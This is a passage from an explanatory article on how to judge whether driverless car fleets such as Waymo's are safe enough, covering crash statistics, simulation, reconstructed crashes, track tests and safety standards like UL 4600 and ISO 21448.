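Deaths of any road user are more common, so they give a somewhat better test. Teoh and colleagues' data imply that human drivers are involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles on the relevant streets. According to Metzger, Waymo had been in three fatal crashes by August 2026, and police blamed it for none. It had driven roughly 300 million miles by then, a distance over which human drivers would have been involved in between six and seven fatal crashes. At the human rate, the chance of three or fewer fatal crashes is about 10 percent, so the record is encouraging but falls short of the usual standard of proof.

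Serious injuries are frequent enough to give a clear result, and many researchers use them as a substitute for deaths. This assumes that a fleet reduces deaths by about the same proportion as serious injuries, which is reasonable for ordinary collisions but less so for an unusual failure such as driving on with a person under the car.

### Simulation, reconstructed crashes and test tracks

Developers can't wait for a billion miles of driving before they release software, and each update makes the miles already driven weaker evidence. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) argue that relying on test driving alone is impractical and that developers need good reasons for confidence before large-scale driving begins.

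Simulation can supply some of them, because a computer can repeat a rare conflict thousands of times. If type i of conflict occurs f times per mile and the software crashes in a share p of its simulated runs, the estimated crash rate is

R = Σ fᵢpᵢ.

The sum only includes conflicts that somebody thought to simulate. Suppose the simulated types add up to one crash every 10 million miles. If a missing type occurs once every 10 million miles and always ends in a crash, the true crash rate is twice the estimate.

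A simulation can also leave out part of the vehicle. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a test of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, in about 6,000 simulated runs. The program crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. But the researchers gave the program the exact position of every object and the state of every traffic light, so the test exposed planning errors but could not reveal missed detections.

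Popov and colleagues do include such errors. In their model, the car detects each hazard on time, detects it late or overlooks it, with probabilities that a developer can estimate from driving data. The model then calculates how often these errors lead to a crash. It treats crashes below 15 metres per second (54 km/h) as minor, which is reasonable for the collisions between cars that it covers. Pedestrians can die at much lower speeds, so applying the same assumption to them would miss most of the danger on city streets.

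Waymo's researchers reconstructed real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver in turn with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because software that doesn't speed or drink won't start the crashes that speeding or drinking caused. The second is better evidence of skill. But all of these crashes began with human mistakes, so they don't include errors that human drivers seldom make, such as passing a school bus to avoid blocking it or pulling over with a woman under the car.

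Track tests use the real car, with real sensors and brakes, so they can reveal faults that a simulation leaves out. A dummy can step from behind a parked van at the same moment in 50 runs. But the engineers choose the dummy, its clothing and the place where it steps out. If nobody thinks of laying the dummy beside a stationary car, the test will miss the fault that Zoox found when a scooter rider fell there.

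All three methods are good at confirming that a known problem is fixed, but finding unknown problems still depends heavily on driving on real roads. A developer should therefore also compare its predictions with what happens there. If a simulation predicted two hard-braking events per 1,000 miles and the fleet has six, the simulation is missing something, and the developer can learn this long before anyone is hurt.

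### What counts as safe enough?

The most common standard is that a driverless car should be safer than the average human driver. Popov and colleagues put the corresponding limit for Germany at one accident per 100,000 hours of driving. The main argument for this standard is that more people would die while waiting for safer cars. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

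But the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Suppose these drivers account for 10 percent of miles and crash six times as often per mile as careful drivers. If careful drivers have one crash per million miles, the average is 1.5. A fleet with 1.2 crashes per million miles would crash 20 percent less often than the average driver but 20 percent more often than a careful one.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act therefore sets a higher standard, requiring automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. China's coming standard uses similar wording. It is hard to measure whether a vehicle meets either standard, because nobody records careful drivers' miles separately from other drivers' miles. Waymo's human reference model is one attempt to calculate what a careful and competent driver would do, but it covers only the driver's response once a conflict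 has begun.

A fleet with a crash rate as far below the average as Waymo's would probably meet this standard on crashes. But competence also includes obeying the rules. A driver who repeatedly entered closed lanes where road crews were working would not count as careful, even if nobody had been hurt.

Another standard is that automation should not increase the risk to any group of people. A hypothetical fleet could lower the total risk and still fail this standard by increasing the risk to one group.

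| Pedestrians hit over the same distance | Human drivers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90 | 10 |
| Children | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 25 |

A fleet could hit 75 percent fewer pedestrians overall but 50 percent more children. This is a realistic concern because research detectors miss children much more often than adults. Waymo's published comparison doesn't separate pedestrians by age, so it can't rule this out, but with only seven injury crashes in total, any increase for children would have to be a small number of crashes.

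Applied strictly, this standard could block a fleet that saved many lives if it slightly raised the risk for one small group. It also needs far more data, since each group has fewer crashes. A practical version would test specific groups that have a plausible reason for higher risk, such as children or wheelchair users.

A safety case is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with each claim resting on evidence that others can check. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what such an argument should cover for vehicles without a driver. The developer has to show that it has considered each hazard and can support its claims about them, but the standard doesn't prescribe a crash rate.

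The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation. The Cruise collision is an example. Developers who follow the standard are meant to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones.

A fleet could have an excellent crash rate but an incomplete safety case. For example, its developer might have no evidence that the car would stay still with a person trapped underneath it, even if this had never happened. A convincing safety case can also turn out to be wrong. Teoh and colleagues note that a lower crash rate than human drivers' does not by itself make a fleet "safe", and Waymo likewise uses its crash data to check its safety case after release, not to replace it.

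That check works best when a single event can disprove a claim. One such claim would have been that Waymo's cars wait for a school bus until the stop arm retracts. The first known violation after the August 2025 update would have disproved it five weeks before the company approved a correction, without anyone waiting for a crash.
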